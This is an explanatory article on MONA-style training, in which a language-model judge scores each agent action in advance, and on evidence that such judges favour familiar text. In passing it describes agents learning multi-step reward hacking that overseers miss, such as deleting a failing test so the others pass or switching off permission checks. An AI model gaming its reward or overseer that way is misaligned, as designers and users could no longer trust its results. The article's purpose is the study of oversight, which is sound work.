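# Preference of language-model judges for conventional actions over novel effective strategies

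## Training an agent on an overseer's predictions

Developers train many AI agents, systems that carry out a task over several steps, by reinforcement learning, in which the agent's actions are scored and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score can come from results, such as whether a program passes its tests. It can also come from an overseer (the person or system that supplies the reward) that predicts how useful an action will be before its results are known. A language-model overseer may give high scores to conventional actions, those that a competent practitioner would often take in the situation, and low scores to rarer actions that would work better. Such a preference could keep agents to strategies that people can understand, but it could also limit how capable the agents become.

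Suppose a coding agent has to repair a software project in which one of 400 tests fails on the company's server but passes on every programmer's own machine. Most programmers would start by reading the server's error log. The agent instead proposes to make a temporary copy of the project, delete half of the other tests from it, and run the rest. If one of those other tests leaves behind a file that causes the failure, repeatedly halving the tests will identify it in about nine rounds. But the proposal looks careless, and it may waste an afternoon. A language model serving as the overseer, called a judge, has to score the proposal before it is run, using only the bug description, the agent's earlier steps and the proposal itself.

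How much that number matters depends on the training method.

### Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA

An action is whatever the agent does in one step, such as running a command, sending a message, or editing a file. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it can react to. The state is the situation in which the agent acts. For a language-model agent, this is mostly the text of the task and of everything that has happened so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In practice, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each thing it might write next. A reward is a number attached to a step, and the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy.

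Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the ordinary objective as the reward for the current action plus the value of the state that comes next. For the first step of an episode (one full attempt at the task), the policy should maximise the expected value of

r(s₁, a₁) + γ·r(s₂, a₂) + γ²·r(s₃, a₃) + …

where s is a state, a is an action, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. If the halving plan leads to a working repair six steps later, the reward for the repair flows back to the odd first step and makes that step more likely next time. Nobody has to understand why it helped. Much of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this backward flow, and so does a particular danger, because an agent can just as easily learn an early step that sets up reward hacking: getting high reward through behaviour the designers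 would reject if they understood it.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts the flow. It trains each action on one quantity only:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The instantaneous reward, r_I, is the reward the environment gives for the current step. The approval reward, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA excludes rewards from later steps by setting γ to zero in the longer formula, which removes every term after the first, and then adds r_A to the first term. Its optimization horizon, the number of steps (including the current one) whose rewards affect how training treats the current action, is therefore one. This is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps are jointly needed, even when the overseer would never have detected the hack.

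David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that r_I will often be zero on intermediate steps because the agent has not achieved the outcome yet. On those steps, approval is the whole reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint that has not been peer reviewed, includes only an approval term in its objective. In the language-model experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, a single score per step serves as both terms.

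### Where the idea came from

Though the name is recent, Farquhar and colleagues trace the idea to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents of 2014, which would choose whichever action their overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Ought, a research organisation, argued for a broader approach called process-based systems, in which people break a task into pieces they can understand and supervise the reasoning at each one. Outcome-based systems, by contrast, learn end to end from supervision of final results. Ought's case was partly practical, since long-range forecasting, policy decisions or theoretical research may have no outcome available to train on, and partly about safety, since systems that learn from an outcome measure may learn to game it.

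Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released MONA in January 2025 and published it in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They offer it as preparation for agents whose strategies people could no longer evaluate, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

Lindner told Filan that the project began as a study of process supervision, and that the team found much confusion about what the term meant. Some people had used it for exactly what is now called MONA. In current work on reasoning models, it typically means rewarding individual steps while still optimising the sum of those rewards over the episode.

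Summing step rewards differs from MONA in how it treats unusual actions. With summed rewards, a judge may give the halving plan a low score, but the eventual repair adds its own reward to the total and can outweigh that score. Under MONA, only a high r_I for that step can outweigh it. The methods also differ in safety. Farquhar and colleagues observe that summing rewards encourages an agent to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high outcome reward, so the agent can still learn undesired strategies that nobody detects.

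In this respect, ordinary chatbot training is closer to MONA than much of what is now called process supervision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers typically optimise a single response against a rating, which Lindner described to Filan as "kind of MONA already". MONA extends this to agents that work over long periods. Lindner gave the example of a research task, where a developer might let the agent act for an hour and then judge whether its approach is good, while the usual method would let it act for a day and evaluate the final result.

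### Why approval has to come before the result

An overseer could judge an agent's first step more accurately by letting the agent continue and scoring the step after seeing how things turn out. MONA forbids this by requiring that approval not depend on direct observation of the action's consequences. A reward computed from what happened after the agent acted is an outcome reward, whatever its label, and any result the overseer consults lets later reward influence the earlier step's score. In the extreme case that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment, does the calculation that reinforcement learning would have done, and returns the answer as "approval", which makes the method ordinary reinforcement learning again.

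The rule also excludes some less obvious shortcuts. One is to have a model finish the task many times from a given step and score the step by the share of attempts that succeed. Such a score is still made up of outcomes, though not the real outcome of the agent's own attempt. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes". When the team tried a variant in which a frozen model finished the task, reward hacking came back.

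The overseer can still use plenty of other evidence, including a language model's assessment, thousands of hours of human research into the likely effects, or the agent's own explanation of why the action is valuable. Using the agent's explanation, however, makes it easier for the agent to win approval for a bad action within a single step. In every case, the score depends on how good the action seems in advance.

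The overseer can be shown some very immediate effects of an action. In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended that the overseer of a computer-using agent see the state right after each action, mostly because this seems safe and would help avoid simple errors, such as approving a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table. The overseer would still learn little from the page that opens after a click about whether the agent eventually gets the table.

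### What the judge receives and returns

A judge reads text and returns a number. The table compares the invented failing-test case with a judge from the MONA experiments.

| | The halving plan (invented) | Test-writing judge of Farquhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out why one test fails on the server | A short Python programming problem |
| History | The agent's earlier commands and their output | None, since this is the agent's first step |
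| Proposed action | Delete half of the other tests in a scratch copy and run the rest | Up to ten tests for the problem |
| Absent from the prompt | Whether the agent ends up fixing the bug | The program that the agent writes next, and whether it works |
| Score | 0 to 1, for expected usefulness | 0 to 1, for validity and correctness |

In the experiment behind the right-hand column, the agent first writes tests for a problem and then writes a program to pass them. The judge is Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter language models, and it stays fixed while the agent trains. The judge is prompted to work out the right answer for every test. It gives a test 1 point if the input is legitimate and the expected answer is correct, 0.3 points if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise, then returns the average. In the prompt's worked example, the function adds two numbers. A test that expects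 5 + 2 to give 7 gets 1 point and a test that expects −1 + 2 to give −1 gets 0.3, so the average is 0.65.

That prompt includes no question about how useful the tests will be later. Farquhar and colleagues count the score as approval because the tests affect the final goal, correct code, only indirectly. This is reasonable for a controlled experiment, but it means that the judge was checking facts about short pieces of code. Scoring the halving plan requires predicting how much it will help, given the bug and the earlier steps. A judge's success at checking facts is weak evidence that it can make such predictions.

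Although the judge's narrow prompt concerned correctness, Lindner told Filan that the judge probably also had some bias towards more comprehensive tests. He thought this was the main reason the MONA agent did not end up writing trivial ones. This is an informed guess by someone who worked on the experiment, since the team never tested a reward for correctness alone, which would have settled the question. If he is right, a judge's score can reflect preferences that nobody wrote into the prompt, though in this case the preference was useful.

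### Where the agent's foresight comes from

Once the judge has scored an action, training updates the agent in the usual way, raising the probability of actions that scored better than the agent's actions usually do in such a state and lowering the probability of those that scored worse. The agent still carries out its action and moves on to the next step, but later rewards don't affect the update for that earlier action.

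Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways a trained agent can learn to take the future into account. In foresight-via-optimization, training credits early steps with rewards that arrive later. In foresight-via-reward, the overseer predicts the future effects of the current step and includes that prediction in the step's reward. MONA relies entirely on foresight-via-reward, so any foresight the agent learns from this training comes from the overseer.

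The agent may well have some foresight before this training starts, because a language model has learned to imitate text by people who plan, and MONA does not remove those habits. An agent might therefore propose the halving plan in its first episode. Whether it still proposes such plans after a thousand updates depends on the scores they receive. Farquhar and colleagues expect that an agent could come up with a novel strategy and explain to people why it would work, so the judge does not have to think of the plan itself. But the explanation has to convince the judge without a result to look at.

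In an invented example, starting with the error log leads to a repair in 50% of attempts and starting with the halving plan in 90%. A repair earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 1. Given enough attempts at both, ordinary reinforcement learning comes to favour the halving plan, because its expected return is 0.9 rather than 0.5. Under MONA, both first steps have an r_I of zero, so only the judge's scores separate them. If the judge gives the log 0.8 and the halving plan 0.4, training favours the log, and it would do so even if the halving plan worked every time. A fixed judge will keep giving the same scores because it never sees the results.

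## What it means for a judge to undervalue an unusual action

A score of 0.4 is too low for a halving plan that ends in a repair nine times out of ten, but that alone doesn't show that the judge is biased against unusual plans. Most proposals that look like this one may fail, and the judge has to allow for that. Whether the score is unreasonable depends on how rare the action is, how well actions of its kind usually work, and what the judge assumed about the agent's next steps.

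### How conventional an action is

One measure of an action's conventionality is the share of competent practitioners who take it when they face the same situation. This share can be calculated in professional Go, a board game with extensive records of past play. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. More than half of these novel moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings had become new by move 21. After that, nearly every position is new to professional play, even when the moves themselves are routine.

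How common an action is depends on how broadly one defines the situation. A language-model agent's situation includes its entire history, and two histories almost never match, so anyone counting how often agents take an action in a given situation must decide which differences to ignore.

The other way is to have a trained model estimate how likely the action is. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. For text, the usual measure is the surprise score, which is low when the text is predictable. It is the average negative log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that a language model gives the text.

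The surprise score can mislead when the text is short. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a study of language models that write and judge short stories, found that a model reading a story without context gives low probabilities to the first few tokens because it has no information yet about the topic. This hardly affects the average in a long story, but one model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token (a nat is the unit of surprise when the logarithm is natural). Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by placing the writing prompt before the story and averaging over the story's tokens only. Agents' actions are often a single short command, so the model scoring them should also read the task and the history first.

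Even with that precaution, the two measures can disagree. Suppose the coding agent proposes to "peruse the machine's chronicle of misfortunes". This means reading the error log, which is the standard first step, but almost no programmer would word it that way. The proposal is conventional by a count of practitioners, yet a language model assigns it a very low probability. "Delete half of the tests and run the rest" is the reverse case, because the step is rare but the wording is plain.

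Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, explain part of the mismatch. Different wordings of one thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability, so each wording looks less likely than the thing itself. The remedy is to add up the wordings:

P(action | situation) = sum of P(wording | situation) over all wordings of that action

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) applies this kind of sum to the synonyms of multiple-choice answers. If forty ways of saying "read the log" each have a probability of 1.5%, the action has a probability of 60%, even though no single wording is likely. Nobody can list every wording of an open-ended action, but an experimenter could approximate the sum by sampling a few hundred proposals from a model and grouping them by what they would do.

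Averaging over tokens can also hide an unusual decision. Suppose a plan has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a surprise of 1 nat each and the one that names the odd choice has a surprise of 9 nats. The average is 1.08 nats, barely above the 1.00 of a wholly routine plan. An action is conventional if practitioners commonly take it, and the surprise score only approximates this. An experiment that relies on the score may therefore detect a preference about wording and miss one about actions.

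### How effective it is

An action's effectiveness is its true long-run value, which is the average total reward over many attempts if the agent takes the action and then continues as it actually would. The halving plan is effective even though it fails one time in ten, and a single failure is little evidence against it.

Shin and colleagues could estimate such values because Go programs now play better than any person. They used one, KataGo, to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each decision and compared the win rate after the professional's move with the win rate after the program's preferred move. Few tasks have such a good way to measure the value of an action. For a coding agent, an experimenter would have to restart the task from the same state many times with each possible first step and count the successful repairs.

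The reward also has to measure what the designers want. An agent that deletes the failing test will make all 399 remaining tests pass without fixing the bug. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when an agent earns a high reward with a strategy people cannot understand, the strategy may be a good one that nobody had discovered, or a bad one that is rewarded by mistake. They do not think people can generally tell which. True value therefore means how well an action serves the designers' real aims, and a novel effective action is one that practitioners rarely take but that has higher true value than the conventional choice.

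### Justified caution

A judge that does not know an action's true value has two things to go on: how well actions of that kind usually turn out, and what it can make out about this particular proposal. A well-calibrated judge, one whose scores match average results, combines them. In a simple model, its expected score is

w × true value + (1 − w) × prior mean

The prior mean is the average true value of actions of that kind. The weight w, between 0 and 1, reflects how reliably the judge can assess the particular case. It equals the variance of true values among such actions divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's reading errors. If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5. Statisticians call the pull toward the group average "shrinkage".

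The following figures are invented.

| | Novel action | Conventional action |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Prior mean | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Weight on evidence | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected score | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.69 |

The novel action is better than the conventional one by 0.20, but the judge scores it 0.09 lower. The judge starts with a lower prior for the novel action and has fewer similar cases to compare it with, so it gives less weight to the evidence in the action's favour.

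The judge has made no error it could correct with the information it has. Most novel proposals that look this promising are worse than this one, and their average true value is 0.60, so raising all their scores would make the scores less accurate. Training would still push the agent toward the worse action, which means an unbiased judge can hold an agent back. Better evidence would help. With the other figures unchanged, the novel action gets the higher score once its weight rises above 0.65.

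How low the prior should be is an empirical question, and the answer can change. Shin and colleagues found that before superhuman Go programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on their index of decision quality, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Observers were therefore right, on average, to distrust an unprecedented move. The gap then shrank by about 0.52 points, to almost nothing. The professionals who played these moves had presumably rejected other unusual moves they thought were bad, so an agent's unfiltered proposals might deserve a lower prior.

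In the story study, Nik Khah and Bahreini rated the coherence of eight pairs of stories from one model without knowing which story in each pair was meant to be less predictable. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones, and the raters thought the more predictable story was better in six pairs. This sample is too small to establish a rate, four of the pairs were chosen for being extreme, and the study tested stories rather than actions. But a judge that marked down those three stories would have been reacting to broken logic, such as a river that appears on a map but is described in the next line as long gone.

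Caution is no longer justified once the prior is out of date. If novel actions in the table now averaged 0.5, a judge that updated its prior would give this one 0.70, just enough to win, while a judge that had learned from older records would still give it 0.60.

### Who finishes the job

A first step is useful only because of what follows it, so judging its usefulness in advance requires assuming who will continue and how. Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to do this without using observed outcomes. The overseer can predict how it would complete the task itself and approve an action that would help it do so, or it can estimate how useful the action is assuming the agent will continue. They consider the first one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, since the overseer would have to be able to carry out the whole plan. They expect the second will often be the right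 approach, and they used it for the approval rewards in their language-model experiments.

A language model that scores a step without being told who will continue from there may assume an ordinary practitioner. An invented two-step version of the failing-test problem shows the effect of this assumption. The agent first either reads the error log or runs half of the tests, and then decides how to go on. Reading the log leads to a repair in 50% of attempts, whoever continues. Running half of the tests leads to a repair in 90% of attempts if the agent then keeps halving, but in only 40% if it goes back to the log, because the detour has used up time.

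A judge that assumes an ordinary programmer will take over and go back to the log scores running half of the tests at 0.40 and reading the log at 0.50. Its arithmetic is correct, and it may have no prejudice against the unusual step. It scores that step lower because it assumes the programmer won't keep halving the tests. If it instead assumed that the agent would keep halving with probability p, the score would be 0.40 + 0.50p, which beats reading the log when p is above 0.2.

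The value of the unusual first step also depends on how likely the agent is to follow through. Early in training, the agent might keep halving only one time in ten, which makes the first step worth 0.45 and the log the better choice. If it later learns to follow through, the same step is worth close to 0.90. The judge can account for this change only if the proposal or the history indicates how the agent intends to continue.

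Farquhar and colleagues prove a result that shows where this limit lies. Let π be an expert's policy, and let the approval reward be the value that the expert would go on to obtain from the next state. MONA then picks the action that maximises

Q_π(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + expected value of the next state if the expert continues

The resulting agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because at each step it can replace the expert's choice with a better one. This is called a one-step improvement. But each action's approval is always based on the expert taking over at the next step. If a plan needs two departures from expert practice in a row, and the first is harmful without the second, the first gets a low score however good the full plan is.

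### Bias proper

A judge is biased when it lowers an action's score for being unfamiliar by more than the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a score of 0.60 for the novel action in the table, but the judge returns 0.50 because it has rarely encountered such a proposal. The 0.60 already includes a low prior that accounts for the poor record of novel actions, so the further deduction of 0.10 is bias.

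Economists draw a similar distinction between statistical and taste-based discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of an insurer that charges men more because men have more accidents. This is statistical discrimination, because the insurer uses group averages to predict better. In taste-based discrimination, an employer acts as if it had a preference against a group and gives up profit by turning away excellent applicants. Gary Becker, the economist who introduced the idea in 1957, included employers who bear a group no ill will and are merely "ignorant of their true efficiency". His broad definition suits language models because we can apply it without establishing whether a model has anything like a distaste for novelty. Under this definition, a judge with an outdated prior is biased, whatever its history.

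Surface features can change a judge's verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for answers that come first. To separate bias from ordinary mistakes, it measures bias only on judgments that were initially correct. This works when a correct verdict is available, but the correct score for an agent's next action depends on results that nobody has seen yet, so a test for bias has to obtain those results.

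### The equal-score test

The test that separates bias from justified caution compares actions with the same score. Do the unusual ones turn out better? In symbols, a judge without bias satisfies

E[outcome | score = s, unusual] = E[outcome | score = s, conventional]

for every score s, where E means the average. Imagine that an experimenter collects 800 proposals to which a judge gave about 0.6, half of them conventional and half unusual, and carries them all out. If about 60% of each group succeed, the judge's caution was justified. If 60% of the conventional proposals and 72% of the unusual ones succeed, the judge undervalued the unusual ones, and with 400 in each group the gap is too large to put down to chance. With 50 in each group it would not be.

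In *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) derived this condition from Becker's work and applied it at LinkedIn. One algorithm there scored members on how likely they were to apply for a newly posted job and attract a recruiter's attention, then notified those with high scores. Among members with equal scores, men got better results than women, so the algorithm had underestimated men relative to women. They calculated that correcting the scores would have raised the total result by almost 1% with the same number of notifications.

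The equal-score test also detects wrong assumptions about how the agent will continue. In the two-step example, the judge gives the unusual first step a score of 0.40, but the step succeeds in 90% of attempts if the agent keeps halving. An experimenter can have ordinary programmers finish the task from the same point to find out whether the judge disliked the step or misjudged what would follow. If the step then succeeds only 40% of the time, the judge's score was accurate for those programmers but not for the agent.

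Comparing a judge's scores for a novel and a conventional action of equal true value cannot show whether the judge undervalues the novel one, because even a perfectly calibrated judge will score them differently. If both actions in the earlier table have a true value of 0.90, the novel one still has an expected score of 0.60, while the conventional one has 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.85. The gap of 0.25 comes entirely from the priors and the weights. The same shrinkage raises the scores of bad novel actions, so one with a true value of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.20.

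Nik Khah and Bahreini write that a test of a judge's preference for novelty has to hold value fixed, which looks like the opposite advice. Holding value fixed makes sense for stories, because most of what makes a story good is on the page and a competent judge can see it. In the shrinkage model, w is then close to 1 and the prior hardly matters. But an action's value lies mostly in what happens later, so comparing actions of equal value doesn't separate a judge's caution from its bias.

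Equal value is also hard to establish. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen, 2024) studied 148,019 Dutch pupils whose teachers recommended them for secondary-school tracks. Children from families with lower income and education got lower recommendations than other children with the same test scores, which many people had read as teacher bias. But test scores are noisy measures of ability, and the noise accounted for 35 to 43% of the gap. An experimenter who matches actions by their results in three trial runs has the same problem. If novel actions are worse on average, a novel action with three successes is more likely to have been lucky than a conventional one with the same record.

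Two easier comparisons also mislead. The first compares how often the judge approves conventional and unusual actions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) warns that such benchmark tests go wrong when they leave out relevant information, and this one ignores the possibility that unusual proposals really are worse. The second compares the average results of the actions the judge approved. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show the flaw with police searches. Suppose some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and others 75%, while for black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers who search anyone above 10%, regardless of race, will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. These rates differ under the same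 standard because the drivers above the threshold have different chances of carrying contraband. Approved actions can differ in the same way, so conventional and unusual actions have to be compared at each score.

Running the test takes some effort, because the most relevant actions are those that the judge scored low and that a trained agent would seldom take. Yu and Saint-Jacques usually had no results for people whom the algorithm passed over. The test is easier to run on a coding agent, because an experimenter can execute rejected proposals in an isolated copy of the project.

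A judge can also pass the test without assessing each proposal on its merits. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can match the average repayment rate in each neighbourhood and still deny loans to people who would have repaid. Similarly, suppose that a third of unusual proposals come with a sound argument and succeed 70% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. A judge that gives every one of them 0.3 is right on average but ignores the arguments that distinguish the two groups. An experimenter should therefore also check whether the unusual actions that turn out better get higher scores than the other unusual actions.

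### Noise and disapproval

Random error raises scores as often as it lowers them. A judge that gives the same proposal 0.5 on one reading and 0.7 on the next is noisy. Averaging several readings reduces noise but not a consistent bias. Noise can even favour novelty if the judge doesn't allow for it. If the judge reported its raw impression without shrinkage, the novel and conventional actions in the table that both looked like 0.90 would get equal scores, though on average the novel ones would be worth 0.60 and the conventional ones 0.85.

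Farquhar and colleagues tested noisy foresight in a small grid game where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. They added random noise to an accurate approval reward. As the noise grew, the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to perform well, but even with large noise, at least one horizon gave good results without reward hacking. This is mildly reassuring about random noise, but it offers little help in predicting what happens when errors consistently undervalue rare actions. The experiment also didn't include a language-model judge, which might make such errors.

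An overseer may also give a low score to an action that it expects to work. If the coding agent proposes to switch off the server's permission checks, the failing test might well pass, but the overseer would still be right to refuse with a score of 0.1. If the equal-score test counted passing tests as success, it would wrongly class such refusals as undervaluation, because the actions would succeed far more often than their scores imply. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the general problem label bias. For example, a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk of minority defendants, because arrests measure crime imperfectly and unevenly. The outcome used in the equal-score test therefore has to include the harms that justify a low score.

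Rarity is a poor guide to harm. One common training method keeps an agent close to its original policy, but Farquhar and colleagues note that an action's distance from that policy is not directly connected to its danger. For example, halving the tests in a scratch copy is unusual but nearly harmless, while restarting a live server is routine but can lose customers' data. Asking the judge to estimate separately whether an action will work and whether it is acceptable would reveal a deliberate refusal. The equal-score test could then use only the estimate of success.

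## Do language-model judges prefer familiar text?

A judge might give the halving plan a low score simply because its training data contained few similar plans. Researchers have looked for a preference for familiar text mostly in judges that compare chatbot answers or short stories, where they can measure how predictable each text is. Several studies have found some preference for predictable text, though it is hard to separate from preferences about quality, style and length. One study tracked judges during training and found almost no sign that training strengthens the preference. None of these studies had judges score an agent's actions.

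### How a judge could come to favour the familiar

Developers usually build a judge by first training a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then tuning it to produce answers that people rate highly.

Either stage could create a preference for familiar text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that text with high perplexity often comes from subjects that the judge saw little of in training and may not fully understand. The tuning stage could pass on a preference that human raters already have. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to well-known findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like what they have seen before and to believe what is easy to read. They model the rating of a response y to a prompt x as

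r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's true usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability a base model assigns to the response, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how much raters reward typicality. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally useful responses tends to get the higher rating.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and checked whether the more predictable response was rated more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* reports an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response whose advantage in predictability was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points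 more likely to be rated more helpful than one whose advantage was one standard deviation below average.

The matching controls only for correctness. Of two equally correct answers, one may be clearer, more complete or better organised, and a base model that has read a lot of edited prose may give that answer a higher probability. In that case, α partly reflects real quality rather than bias. A larger analysis of 28,283 pairs, which adjusted for differences in correctness, gave values of 0.46 and 0.49, but it has the same weakness.

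Zhang and colleagues also checked how often five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in four preference datasets. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the preferred response may simply have been better and because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets.

The bias matters for training because standard preference tuning amplifies it. In theory, the tuned model gives each response a probability proportional to

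π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the base model. Suppose that two jokes are equally funny and the base model tells the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and the tuned model tells the first joke 94% of the time.

This result describes what a model writes. A reward model, which developers train to predict people's ratings, would probably learn typicality bias too, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of those ratings can preserve the bias. But many judges are ordinary chat models prompted for a verdict. Such a model can learn to write typical text without learning to score it higher, so its behaviour as a judge needs a separate test.

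### Perplexity and self-preference

Early interest in perplexity came from trying to explain why models often judge their own answers generously. The study by Wataoka and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024, used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which a person compared answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges in the study.

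To test whether familiarity explained this, they calculated each answer's perplexity under six of the judges. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between answers A and B, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose A in each group. Four of the six judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did.

They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the judges, the win rates at a given difference in perplexity were about the same in both groups. Models also gave their own answers lower perplexity on average. Self-preference might therefore be a preference for familiar text, whoever wrote it. If so, a judge could undervalue good but unfamiliar text from any author, even if it can't recognise its own work.

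Comparing judges with voters in the same bin accounts, on average, for quality as people see it. But the experimenters didn't vary the perplexity of any answer. If predictable answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, and judges care about those features more than people do, the same pattern would appear. GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, was left out of this part of the study because its perplexities were unavailable, so the study couldn't test whether perplexity explains that preference. In additional runs, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models favored low-perplexity answers more than people did.

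*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges also favour answers from related models. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts. The study then compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, so that strong answers would not be mistaken for a judge's bias. Yi's judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 0.497 of the available support, or about half, while the other three judges gave them 0.421. Averaged over the four families, answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges.

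Human verdicts did not explain this advantage. For the 248 comparisons with an agreed human verdict, adding that verdict to the analysis changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382.

Predictability accounted for much more of the bias. Judges gave answers from their own family an average surprise score of 0.69 nats per token, compared with 1.38 for other families' answers. In the full set of comparisons, adding the difference in predictability to the regression cut the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share of the bias that familiarity causes. Coefficients in this type of regression can change for technical reasons when a variable is added, and a shared cause could make answers both more predictable and better liked. They also measured predictability over only the first 400 characters of each answer.

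Predictability itself had a modest effect. Its coefficient was 0.144 log-odds per standard deviation, so a judge with no other reason to choose would give an answer that was one standard deviation more predictable about 53.6% of the support. The true preference may be somewhat stronger, because the analysis counted a comparison as a draw whenever the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, which happened 55.4% of the time. This instability would be a serious problem for anyone using these judges to supply rewards, whether or not they care about novelty.

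Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether perplexity could explain many judges' bias toward answers in English. They gave judges multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, written in different languages. To reduce the effect of wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in the judge's own style and measured perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. Their method comes closer than those of the other studies to measuring how expected an answer's content is.

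The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was between −0.3 and −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even this may overstate its influence, because a judge that can identify the right answer will both assign it lower perplexity and choose it, without any bias toward familiar text.

Language also affected the judges' choices, even when perplexity was accounted for. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for judging in many languages, was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was in English. This additional effect was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. A judge can evidently disfavour something uncommon in ways that token probabilities do not capture, so a weak correlation with perplexity is limited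 reassurance about how it will treat uncommon actions.

### Judges of creative writing

Stories are a useful test because originality is part of what makes them good. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) uses 100 stories that people posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 written by five recent models. Human raters and one language-model judge scored every story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who wrote it.

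People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, with averages of 3.16 and 3.27, a gap that could easily be chance. The judge gave every AI story the full 5 points for creativity and the human stories an average of 4.90. It scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities, but people's ratings favored them by a statistically significant margin on only two, authenticity and elaboration. Among the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had almost no relation to people's ratings.

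The judge also tended to give lower scores to stories with higher perplexity, even for novelty and originality. Human ratings also fell slightly as perplexity rose, most clearly for effectiveness, where the correlation was −0.23, so the judge's scores may not reflect a direct preference for the conventional. Some unpredictable stories are harder to follow, which could lower their scores. The AI stories may also have had both lower perplexity and higher scores, in which case the judge's preference for AI-style prose could by itself produce the correlation between its scores and perplexity.

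This design hides the author's identity, but the human and AI stories answered different prompts and could also differ in plot and polish. The results are therefore fairly direct evidence that the judge favours AI-style writing, but much weaker evidence that it would reject an original idea that a model had written up in the usual AI style. The study also used a single judge, whose scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room to distinguish one AI story from another.

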